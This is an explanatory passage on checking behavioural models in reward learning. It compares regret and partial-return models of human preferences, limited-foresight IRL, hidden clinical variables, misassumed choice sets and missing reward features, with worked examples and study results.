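A test of fit can show that a behavioural model is wrong, but finding a replacement requires at least one rival model. The analyst writes down two or more models and checks on simulated data that the planned observations could distinguish them. The analyst then fits every model to data from the same people and compares how well each predicts held-out choices and how closely its simulations resemble the real behaviour. Finally, the analyst checks whether the inferred reward depends on the model, because models with very different predictions may give the same reward, while a small difference in predictions may reverse it.

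### Two accounts of a preference between clips

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, ran such a comparison on preference data. In a common way of training robots and game-playing programs, people watch two short clips of behaviour, called segments, and pick the one they prefer. Researchers had usually assumed that people compare the segments' partial returns, the sums of the rewards within each segment:

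$$P(\sigma_1 \text{ over } \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r)\big)}$$

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions were. The regret of a segment is the return its actions give up compared with acting as well as possible:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest Q-value in state $s$. The regret model uses the same choice formula, with minus the regret in place of the partial return. If every action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting, the values of the states in the middle cancel:

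$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 unit of reward per step and is four steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people will prefer each clip half the time. After the first clip the van needs two more steps, for a total of −4. That is the best possible total, so the regret is 0. After the second clip it needs six more steps, for a total of −8, so the regret is 4. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

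The models can also predict opposite preferences. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape, while another speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. Only the scrape lowers the reward within a clip, so the partial return model predicts a preference for the clip of the car that is about to crash.

### Checking that the data can separate the models

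Model recovery means simulating data from each model, fitting all the models to every simulated dataset, and counting how often the true one fits best. Suppose that for a pair of clips the partial return model predicts a 50% split and the regret model, assuming very noisy choices, predicts 60%. With 100 choices, the true model fits better in about 86% of datasets simulated from partial return and 82% of those simulated from regret. With 400 choices, the figure is about 98% for both models. An analyst who could collect only 100 choices would therefore know in advance that a narrow win is weak evidence.

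Collecting more choices doesn't help distinguish the two models if the pairs are badly chosen. The models make identical predictions when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and the outcome of every action is certain. Knox and colleagues used three-step segments and deliberately included many pairs for which the models predict opposite preferences. This makes the test more sensitive, but the predictions would probably differ less often on ordinary segments.

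Knox and colleagues also simulated preferences from each model on 100 random maps and learned rewards from them. Each model learned the best rewards from preferences it had generated. When the researchers swapped the data, the partial return model did better on preferences based on regret than the regret model did on preferences based on partial return. The regret model may therefore be more sensitive to misspecification. The experiment scored the learned rewards rather than how well each model fit the preferences, so it shows that the choice of model matters but not how reliably an analyst would pick the right one.

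### What 50 people preferred

For the human data, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. They described the rewards to the players as amounts of money: 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, −1 or −2 per step depending on the road surface, and small changes for coins and roadblocks. Because the researchers chose the reward, they could test how people turn a known reward into preferences.

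Each player then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed players who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They fitted one number for each model, the scale of the reward, and calculated the average loss on held-out preferences. The loss is the log score per answer with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The last column converts it back into a typical probability:

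| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Three free weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Over 1,812 preferences, the regret model's total log score is about 85 higher than the partial return model's. This gap is hard to attribute to chance, even though the differences look small. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, which the partial return model cannot explain.

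The model in the bottom row gives separate weights to the value of the starting state, the partial return and the value of the final state. The regret model fixes these weights at −1, 1 and 1, and the partial return model fixes them at 0, 1 and 0. The best-fitting weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People therefore cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about what it earned on the way. The regret model fit the data better than the partial return model but is still wrong, because people gave the van's starting position only about half the weight that regret requires.

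### What the choice of model did to the learned reward

Knox and colleagues next used each model to learn a reward from the preferences, found the best policy for that reward, and scored the policy with the true reward. On their scale, an optimal policy scores 1 and random driving scores 0. With the first 1,437 preferences, the policy from the regret model scored 0.999 and the policy from the partial return model scored −12.7.

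The failure occurs because the partial return model can't recover a constant in the reward from those pairs. Both clips in each pair had the same number of steps before the end of the game, so adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both partial returns equally. The model therefore fits the preferences equally well whether the reward per step is −1 or +1, and with +1 the van gets the highest return by never arriving.

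The researchers had collected a second batch of preferences to help the partial return model, including pairs of clips that ended at different times. With the full dataset, both models led to near-optimal policies. This is good evidence that a wrong behavioural model can still yield a useful reward, because the true reward was known, and the model that fitted people's preferences less well still led to good driving once the data determined the constant.

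The regret model still reached near-optimal driving more often when the researchers split the preferences into 20 or more parts, with at most about 90 preferences in each. They also tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same true reward, where the difference between the two models was not statistically significant at any sample size.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) takes up the case in which people judge by regret and the analyst assumes partial return. What the analyst learns as the "reward" for an action is then its advantage, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. When outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, this equals

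$$r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

This is potential shaping with $\Phi = V^*$, so the mistaken reward ranks every policy correctly in the original environment. In the van example, the mistaken reward is 0 for a step towards the destination and −2 for a step away.

The mistake can still do harm in two ways. First, if the fitted reward is 1.5 too high on every step, a step towards the destination earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. The van then gains 1 each time it goes back and forth, so it can keep collecting reward without ever arriving. Second, if a new wall blocks the direct road, a reward that depends only on the state and the action gives 0 for driving into the wall but −2 for each step of the detour that leads away from the destination. The van would push against the wall forever, whereas with the true reward of −1 per step it would take the detour.

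### Rivals to regret

The regret model assumes that people can recognize the best action when they see it and that they prefer a good decision to a lucky one. The delivery game could not test the second assumption because it had no randomness. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, distinguish regret from a model they call change in expected return. The latter adds the rewards in the clip to the improvement in the agent's prospects, including any improvement that came from luck.

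Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1% chance of paying 50, so buying it loses 0.5 on average. One clip shows a person buying a winning ticket, and the other shows a person keeping their money. People who judge by the change in expected return, which is 49 for the winner and 0 for the other person, will almost certainly prefer the winner's clip. People who judge by regret, which is 0.5 for the winner and 0 for the other person, will prefer the other clip 62% of the time.

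Other models drop the assumption that people know how the task ought to continue. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a model by Marklund and Van Roy in which people add the rewards in a clip to their own estimate of what will follow. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret, in which people need to understand only what happens under the policy they are evaluating.

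The estimate of what will follow may also depend on how capable the agent seems. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. Someone who prefers the clip of the inland route may doubt the car's driving, but an analyst who assumes the regret model would have to infer that they don't mind a long journey or that they dislike the cliff road itself. In a study with people, Dandekar and colleagues found that beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly affected preferences, and that simple interventions could change those beliefs.

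The models differ in what they assume about the person:

| Model | What the person compares | What the person must know or believe |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Rewards within each clip | Nothing beyond the clip |
| Regret | How far each action falls short of the best one | Which actions are best, and by how much |
| Change in expected return | Rewards plus the improvement in prospects | What each position is worth to an optimal agent |
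| Marklund and Van Roy's model | Rewards plus expected later rewards | Their own expectations, which may be wrong |
| Dandekar and colleagues' model | How good each action is for this agent | How capable the agent is |

Which model fits best can also depend on how researchers collect the preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's preferences follow a chosen model without changing the reward. They showed some people the partial return or regret of each clip, trained others to judge by one of these quantities, and changed only the wording of the question for others. Both showing the values and training people brought preferences close to the target model. Rewording the question had significant effects only for some models and settings. In a follow-up experiment, people had to apply their training to a new task. Those trained on one of the target models gave preferences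 that did not conform to it, perhaps because the procedure had tired them.

An analyst therefore can't assume that the model that did best on the delivery game will also do best with other instructions. It's safer to collect a small set of preferences with the analyst's own interface, on a task with a known reward, and compare the models on those. Researchers who test algorithms on simulated preferences must also choose a decision model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) generates its labels from regret because labels based on partial return don't match human judgements.

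Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most training of language models on human preferences treats a response as a single step, so the rival decision models largely coincide. They can differ when people judge part of a longer process. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by where it is likely to lead and by what the language model could have done instead, two things that partial return leaves out.

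### Limited foresight in two traffic games

Records of actions allow the same kind of comparison. Kim and colleagues compared their model, in which foresight can vary from one situation to the next, with standard adversarial IRL. The standard method trains one network to tell a person's actions from those of a simulated agent, and trains the agent to maximize a reward based on that network's output. The new model trains several agents on one shared reward but with different planning depths, from 2 to 10 steps in the pedestrian game and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds in the driving game. Another network sets the weight of each agent in each situation.

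The researchers held out whole maps and traffic scenarios because neighbouring moments in one episode are nearly identical. This precaution matters a great deal for flexible models such as behaviour cloning, which predicts actions directly without learning a reward. It got 89% of the pedestrians' actions right when trained and tested on the same episodes, but 69% on held-out maps.

On held-out data, the new model's accuracy was nine to ten percentage points higher than the standard method's in both games. Intermediate models show where the gain came from. These are the results from one training run on the driving game:

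| Model | Actions predicted correctly | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 62.4% | 4.39 |
| One fixed planning depth | 65.1% | 2.69 |
| Four depths, mixed equally | 68.8% | 1.53 |
| Four depths, mixed according to the situation | 72.0% | 1.44 |

Most of the improvement in the loss came when the researchers limited the planning depth and mixed four agents. Mixing spreads probability over more actions, which lowers the loss of an overconfident model whether or not people's foresight really varies. Only the last step, which added about three percentage points, let foresight depend on the situation.

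In the held-out driving data, people left the controls alone 79% of the time, so a rule that always predicts "do nothing" would be more accurate than either IRL model. A model that ignored the traffic and gave each action its overall frequency as a probability would have a loss of about 0.8. In the pedestrian game, the new model's loss was 1.58, slightly below the 1.61 that comes from giving all five actions equal probability.

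The standard method's loss in the pedestrian game was 15.7, far worse than guessing. It often assigned almost no probability to what people did. A wrong noise level alone can cause this, so it would be fairer to fit a temperature for each model before comparing losses, much as Knox and colleagues fitted a scale. The new model clearly predicts better than the standard method, but neither describes these players' choices well.

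Simulated episodes reveal errors that don't show up in the prediction scores. In the pedestrian game, agents from the standard method waited 15.5 percentage points less often than people did, and the new model cut this gap to 4.9 points. It also cut the average difference between a person's success rate and their simulated agent's from 28 points to 18. A simple rule based on the time to collision matched how often people took each action to within about 3 points on average, but it took those actions at the wrong moments, so its success rate was off by 51 points.

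The gains were smaller in the driving game. The gap in how often drivers overtook every other car fell only from 12.3 points to 11.9, and the standard method came slightly closer to people's crash rates.

Evidence from real routes is less clear. Kim and colleagues cite work by Barnes and colleagues on Google Maps, in which IRL with a horizon of ten steps predicted routes at least as well as IRL with an infinite horizon. If the two predict about equally well, an analyst can't tell from the routes alone how far ahead drivers plan, and still has to check whether the two horizons lead to different rewards.

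### Do the two foresight models infer the same reward?

Kim and colleagues compared the rewards that the two methods gave to every action in the situations each person had met. The average correlation was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Training the same method twice with different random seeds gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 for pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.88 for drivers. Changing the behavioural model therefore altered the rewards only slightly more than retraining did for pedestrians, and no more than retraining did for drivers.

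Nobody knows these players' true rewards, so the two methods may share the same errors, and the results don't show that the wrong model of foresight left the learned reward undistorted. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the learned reward as a description of each participant in one environment, not as the participant's true reward.

The two models are also more similar than they sound. An agent with a planning depth of two steps uses a learned estimate of the value of what follows. Kim and colleagues show that if this estimate were exact, the expected advantage of every action would be the same at every depth. Agreement between two such models is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with a more serious error, such as when a person doesn't know that a road exists.

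A correlation between two rewards also doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping rank every policy the same way, yet their correlation can be low. Two rewards with a correlation of 0.75 can still disagree in the situations that matter. When a pedestrian was off the road with a car very close, both methods gave a higher reward to stepping forward than to waiting, but the margin was more than four times larger under the standard method (0.20 against 0.05, after conversion to probabilities). To see whether such differences matter, an analyst would have to compare how the two rewards rank policies, including policies that neither method produced.

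One result suggests that the learned rewards are more than a copy of behaviour. The researchers sorted the situations pedestrians faced into ten groups by the pedestrian's position and how close the cars were. Both rewards were higher for moving forward than for waiting in all ten groups, even though people waited more often than they moved forward in six of them. We would expect this if people wanted to cross and waited only because of the traffic.

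### Differences between people

A comparison can identify only the best of the models that the analyst thought of. Adding a flexible benchmark, such as behaviour cloning or the model with three free weights, shows roughly how much predictable behaviour the other models miss. It can't show which reward is right, because even perfect predictions don't determine the reward.

The model that best fits the pooled data may also be wrong for many people. Suppose 30 of 50 people judge clips by regret and 20 judge them by partial return. A comparison on the pooled data could easily favour regret, and an analyst who then applied it to everyone would misinterpret the preferences of 20 people. Similarly, the half weight on the starting position in the delivery game could mean that everyone gave it half weight, or that some people gave it full weight and others ignored it. These possibilities would be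 hard to distinguish with about 36 preferences per person. The Lunar Lander experiment had the same limitation, because the researchers merged ten pilots into a single policy.

Kim and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person, so they could count how many people the new model fitted better than the standard method. It had a lower loss for every participant in both games. Its simulated behaviour improved on the standard method's less consistently. In one training run on the driving game, it came closer to the person's own mix of actions for 32 of the 47 drivers, and closer to how often they overtook every car for 28.

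Estimates for individuals also need a recovery test. Kim and colleagues simulated players from the fitted models and re-estimated their planning depth. The change in a person's planning depth near a vehicle was recovered well, with a rank correlation between true and estimated values of 0.90 for pedestrians and 0.77 for drivers.

A measure of how much foresight varies between situations did worse, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for pedestrians. The researchers also simulated players whose mix of planning depths was the same in every situation. The typical estimated variation for these players was still 0.25, compared with 0.43 for the original simulated players, so a positive estimate is not enough to show that someone's foresight varies.

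The study found that more anxious pedestrians had less variable foresight, with a correlation of −0.30, but the simulations showed that differences in people's overall mix of planning depths can produce a correlation of this size.

The recovery test also covered only the last stage of the method, with the simulated agents' policies held fixed. Kim and colleagues point out that it doesn't separate foresight from noise that changes with the situation. Someone who plans equally far ahead everywhere but becomes more erratic near cars could look like someone whose planning depth changes there.

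## Checking for missing observations, options and features

Comparing decision models will not reveal an error that all the models share. If the dataset lacks something the person saw, every model fitted to those data can wrongly explain the choices that depended on what was missing. The same is true if the person never noticed an option, or cared about something missing from the analyst's list of features. Researchers have developed a check for each of these errors, but every check relies on an assumption about the person that the data can't confirm.

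### When a quarter of decisions look like mistakes

Benac and colleagues describe a hospital where treatment A is better for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is better for everyone else. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, and the doctors always choose correctly, but the dataset doesn't include blood pressure. An analyst sees patients who look alike, 75% of whom received B. With $\beta = 1$, the log-odds of B are $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, so B seems to be worth 1.1 units more than A for every patient. A quarter of the doctors' decisions then look like mistakes.

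This model matches the overall frequencies exactly. But a program that used the inferred reward to choose treatments would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A. Looking for clusters of errors wouldn't help, because the errors cluster by a variable that nobody recorded.

Repeated decisions about the same patient can help distinguish random mistakes from responses to a missing observation. Suppose each patient receives five doses and their blood pressure stays either low or normal throughout. If doctors chose A by mistake a quarter of the time, independently for each dose, only about one patient in 1,000 would receive A all five times. Because the doctors are responding to blood pressure, one patient in four receives A all five times.

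Benac and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement. They first use standard maximum causal entropy IRL to fit one shared reward to all the recorded data. They then freeze that reward and give each episode, such as one patient's hospital stay, its own adjustment. The algorithm looks for the smallest adjustments that make the recorded actions look near-optimal:

$$\min \sum_n \lVert z_n \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{n,t} \text{mismatch}(a_{nt}, \pi_n) \le \zeta$$

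Here $z_n$ is the adjustment for episode $n$, $\pi_n$ is the policy that the adjusted reward implies, $a_{nt}$ is the action at step $t$, and $\zeta$ is the amount of mismatch the analyst will accept. In practice, the algorithm penalizes large adjustments instead of enforcing a strict limit. If every adjustment is zero, this is standard IRL. At the other extreme, each adjustment could encode every action in its episode, which would make the match perfect.

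The size of an adjustment would mean nothing if the algorithm could halve every $z_n$ and double its effect on the reward. To prevent this, Benac and colleagues fix how the adjustment enters:

$$r(z_n, x, a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_{k} \kappa(x, \mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}$$

In this formula, $\bar r$ is the frozen shared reward and $x$ is the recorded observation. Each $\kappa$ is a bump that equals 1 at its centre $\mu_k$ and fades with distance, so the coefficient $z_{n,k,a}$ raises or lowers the reward for action $a$ near that centre. The penalty counts each coefficient once per episode, however many decisions it affects, so representing a lasting fact about a patient, such as low blood pressure, adds little to the penalty.

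In the hospital example, one adjustment is enough. The shared reward puts A 1.1 below B, but A has to be 2.2 above B for a 90% chance of being chosen, so a patient who received A needs an adjustment of 3.3. If the analyst assumed less noisy doctors, with $\beta = 3.3$, an adjustment of 1.0 would be enough. Adjustment sizes are therefore comparable only between analyses that assume the same noise, which is why Benac and colleagues keep the noise fixed.

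The method estimates how much information may be missing, so the analyst can decide whether to collect better data before using the reward. It doesn't correct the shared reward, which still favours B for everyone.

### Hiding information on purpose

Benac and colleagues first tested the method on simulated navigation, where they knew what was missing. An agent moves to a central square and then turns left or right depending on a hidden signal, while the learner sees only the agent's position. Standard IRL predicted almost every action correctly outside the square but only 67.9% inside it. With the adjustments, accuracy inside the square rose to 99.6%, and the average size of an adjustment was 1.2.

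They then added a second turn. When one signal controlled both turns, the average size was 1.1, about the same as before. When each turn had its own independent signal, the average was 2.7. The size therefore tracked the amount of hidden information, not the number of places where that information mattered.

The next tests used a simulator of chemotherapy for a brain tumour, with 30 monthly decisions, and real intensive-care records. The real data covered 1,684 stays by patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, clinicians could give a drug that raises blood pressure, intravenous fluids, both or neither. The researchers hid some of the recorded features from the learner and measured how often the fitted policy's choice matched the real one:

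| Features the learner could see | Standard IRL | With adjustments | Average size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy: all but the weakest predictor | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy: time and two tumour measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy: time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |
| Intensive care: time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
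| Intensive care: time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |

In both settings, the adjustments grew as the researchers hid more of the useful features. Restoring only the weak predictors in intensive care hardly changed the size of the adjustments, so that size depends on how useful the missing features are, not just how many are missing. In the chemotherapy simulator, the adjustments also showed when information was missing. With time as the only feature, standard IRL made most of its errors around months 3, 9 and 22, and the adjustments were largest near those months.

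### How much of the better fit is flexibility?

The rise from 63.2% to 89.4% is much weaker evidence than the changes in size. The intensive-care model has 30 bumps and four possible actions, which gives 120 coefficients for each stay. The dataset has about 100,000 decisions, or roughly 59 per stay, so the model has about twice as many coefficients as decisions. The penalty shrinks most of the coefficients towards zero, but the algorithm still fits them to the same actions it is scored on.

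In the table, the model with adjustments matched slightly more actions when given only the time (90.2%) than when given every recorded feature (89.4%). This hints that flexibility matters, since the adjustments made up for whatever was lost by leaving out the other features. Benac and colleagues also note that earlier methods matched only 50 to 60% of actions on this task, but the comparison is unfair because those methods had no separate coefficients for each stay.

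An analyst could check for this by fitting the coefficients to the first half of each stay and predicting the second half. If the coefficients represent a lasting fact about the patient, they should improve the predictions for the second half too. The analyst could also simulate decisions from the frozen shared model, in which nothing is missing and every deviation is noise, and then run the method on them. If the average size came out at 4, most of the 5.6 would be what the method produces from noise alone. Kim and colleagues needed the same kind of baseline when they found apparent variation in the foresight of simulated players who had none.

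The method also assumes that the clinicians are near-optimal, which Benac and colleagues acknowledge is a prior belief. The hospital data fit either of two explanations: the clinicians err a quarter of the time, or they respond to an unrecorded variable. Which one an analyst prefers depends on whether they trust the clinicians or the dataset more. The adjustments show how much information would have to be missing if the clinicians were making good decisions, but they are not evidence that the clinicians were doing so.

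Lasting habits are the hardest alternative to rule out. If a quarter of the doctors learned an outdated protocol and always give A, their patients will also receive A five times out of five. A mixture of doctors with different priorities would produce the same pattern. It would help to know who treated whom, because habits or priorities are the more likely cause if the adjustments follow the doctor rather than the patient. The analyst could also recover the blood pressure for a sample of patients, perhaps from paper charts, and check whether those who received A had low pressure.

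Hidden variables can also distort what the analyst believes about the effects of an action. In an example from *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a driver responds to the car in front slowing down. The slowing affects both the driver's action and the distance between the cars, but the dataset omits it, and the policy learned by IRL earns only half the driver's reward. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates hidden variables the expert saw, such as seasonal patterns, from those the expert didn't see either. Only the first kind can explain why an apparently poor decision was a good one given what the expert knew.

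### Options the person never considered

An analyst can also misread a choice by being wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. The shopper never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

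The error is easy to detect if the person picks something that the analyst thought was unavailable. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on a safe default behaviour. They concentrate on cases where the chosen option is in both the real set of options and the assumed one, and classify these cases by how the two sets overlap and whether the best option across both sets was available to the person.

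Suppose a shop sells identical packets of peanuts for 3, 5 and 7, and the shopper wants to pay as little as possible. The analyst wants to know how the shopper feels about price. Each row below is an example of one class of error, and the last column gives the average loss that Freedman and colleagues found for that class in their own experiments:

| Packets the shopper saw | Packet bought | Packets the analyst assumes | What the analyst infers | Average loss |
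|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 7 | 3 | 3, 5 | Prefers low prices | 0.04 |
| 3, 5 | 3 | 3, 5, 7 | Prefers low prices | −0.04 |
| 3, 5 | 3 | 3, 7 | Prefers low prices | −0.001 |
| 5, 7 | 5 | 3, 5, 7 | Doesn't care about price | 0.23 |
| 5, 7 | 5 | 3, 5 | Prefers high prices | 2.06 |

The experiments used four grids containing lava. A simulated person picked the best route from a random set of routes, and a robot inferred how the person felt about lava and long journeys. The loss is the true reward earned by a robot that knew the person's real options, minus the true reward earned by the robot being tested. A negative loss means the wrong assumption about the options helped. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2.

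The errors were mild whenever the person could choose the best option. Assuming too many options even helped slightly on average, although it tended to leave the robot less confident than assuming the person's real options would have. Freedman and colleagues prove that the effects of assuming too many and too few options cancel out on average, provided that the person would make the same choice from the real and assumed sets, and that each pair of sets is equally likely to occur with the real and assumed sets swapped.

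The severe error is in the last row. The packet for 5 was the cheapest the shopper saw but the most expensive in the assumed set, so the purchase looks like a preference for high prices. The same error occurred on the grids when the person chose the better of two poor routes and the robot's set contained only better ones. The largest loss in this class was 24.7, but the median loss was zero in every class, so the high average comes from a few large losses.

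Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set when in doubt, since this makes the severe error less likely. In the example, adding the packet for 7 to the assumed set changes the conclusion from a preference for high prices to indifference, which is an improvement but still wrong. Assuming a large set doesn't help with the shopper who saw only the flashy packet, because the assumed set already includes everything that shopper saw, and the flashy packet is the worse of the two in it. A set that is too large can also exaggerate a preference, as in the stockroom example.

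It is better to find out what the shopper's options were. Stock records show what was on the shelf, and pointing out the cheaper packet shows whether the shopper would switch. When neither is possible, the analyst can repeat the inference with several plausible sets of options and check whether the conclusion changes.

Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that the random sets in these experiments are not a realistic model of what people overlook. They also simulated one plausible bias, in which a person hears the word "goal" and considers only routes that end there. The best route in that grid avoided the lava altogether but didn't end at the goal. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected that route, so it lost 0.67, a third of the value of reaching the goal.

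### When no known feature explains a correction

Sometimes the analyst knows what the person saw and could have done, but the reward function lacks a feature that the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) detects this by estimating $\beta$ along with the reward. If some reward in the assumed class explains the person's behaviour, $\beta$ will be high for that reward. If none does, $\beta$ will be low for all of them, because the behaviour will look like noise under each one.

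Rescaling the reward can offset a change in $\beta$, so the robot has to keep the overall size of the reward fixed. Even then, it needs examples with a known cause to learn what counts as a low $\beta$.

Twelve people guided a robot arm that carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high $\beta$ and the correct reward. When they asked people to keep it away from their own bodies, which the reward had no feature for, $\beta$ fell to the lowest values and no reward stood out.

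The same idea works for a single push on a moving robot. Bobu and colleagues compare the person's push $u_H$ with the weakest push $u_H^*$ that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u_H\rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of directions in which the person can push, and $\lambda$ is how much they dislike effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's height, $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$. Someone pushes down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 0.5. A force of 3 straight down would have had the same effect on height, so $\hat\beta = 2/(2 \times 0.25) = 4$. If they push down with a force of 1 and sideways with a force of 3 instead, then $\hat\beta = 2/(2 \times 9) \approx 0.11$. Most of that push did not affect the height, so the person was probably trying to change something else.

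In a study with 12 more people, the robot used this estimate to decide how much to learn from each push. Participants corrected a cup that was too high or tilted, and the robot's model included the relevant feature in only half of the tasks. In those tasks, the new method performed about as well as the standard one. In the others, the standard method treated the push as evidence about other features, so someone who turned the cup upright could accidentally teach the robot a new preference about height. The new method significantly reduced this unintended learning by largely ignoring the push, so the robot still didn't learn that the person wanted the cup upright.

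$\beta$ can be low even when the robot has the right feature. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from it over the whole path, so the best demonstration was to lower the cup at once and keep it low. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed more natural, and a single such demonstration looked noisy. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot identified the right feature.

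The test can also miss a real problem. When people started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that these people cared about the laptop. Paths that passed close to the laptop revealed the error, so the test needs demonstrations that separate the effects of the known and unknown features. A more flexible class of reward functions makes the problem harder to detect, because one of them will fit almost any single demonstration.

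Bobu and colleagues also point out that the test can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong behavioural model. A person who misjudges how the arm moves will push inefficiently even if the robot has every feature it needs. An analyst who finds a low $\beta$ therefore needs other evidence to identify the cause.

### Teaching the robot the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a robot that estimates a $\beta$ below some threshold stops and asks the person to teach it a new feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extends the method. The person provides a few "feature traces" by moving the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away. The feature's value should fall along the trace, so every pair of points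 provides a comparison, and a trace with 20 points provides 190. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, and the robot adds it to its list of features with a weight of zero before learning again from the original push.

Non-experts could teach useful features in a simulated version of the task. When they taught a whole reward one feature at a time, the method's advantage over a neural network trained directly on demonstrations was less clear. The method also relies on the person knowing which feature the robot lacks.

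In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a person corrects a robot by moving an object instead of pushing the robot's arm. A push changes many features at once, but if only a laptop moves and the arm's path stays the same, the person's feedback must be about the laptop.

### Asking about features by name

A feature can be on the robot's list and still be missing from the demonstrations. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study people who care about several things at once but can't attend to all of them while guiding a robot arm. They give each feature its own rationality parameter:

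$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

In this formula, $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature $i$ along the path $\tau$, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how reliably they attend to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product $\beta_i\theta_i$. Someone who cares a lot about the laptop ($\theta = 2$) but hardly attends to it ($\beta = 0.1$) behaves just like someone who attends fully ($\beta = 1$) but cares little ($\theta = 0.2$). A standard algorithm would assume full attention and infer that the person cares little.

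Merker and colleagues look for such features by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations. If ten people all keep the cup upright but pass the laptop at very different distances, they either don't care about the laptop or weren't attending to it. The robot compares the variation with simulations in which the demonstrator does or doesn't attend to each feature, and uses a language model to discard features that nobody is likely to care about. It then names the uncertain feature, asks for new demonstrations that focus on it, and gives it a high $\beta_i$ when learning from them.

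In simulation, this generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. Twelve people then taught a real robot under three conditions: the robot gave no guidance, showed what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was uncertain about. On a scale where the worst and best paths are 1 apart, the quality of the robot's chosen paths rose by 0.021 when it named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed what it had learned.

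Most of this difference came from how the algorithm interpreted the demonstrations. When it treated all features alike, the score fell by 0.017 even for people who had heard the explanation. When it gave the uncertain feature extra weight in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. The explanation still matters, because without it the robot has no good reason to assume people were attending to that feature. People who only watched the robot often misidentified the problem. But the explanation always named the right feature in this study, so the results don't show how well the robot's own diagnosis would have worked.

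The follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the new demonstrations with questions in which the robot shows two paths and asks which is better. The robot starts from what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about the uncertain ones, and chooses questions to reduce its remaining uncertainty. In simulation, this gave 13% better results than the standard method after five questions, and 31% better in the most favourable case. In a study with 12 people, both this starting point and naming the feature helped significantly. The researchers again supplied the correct diagnosis. When the robot wrongly flags a feature that people had demonstrated well, it discards good information and needs extra questions to recover it.

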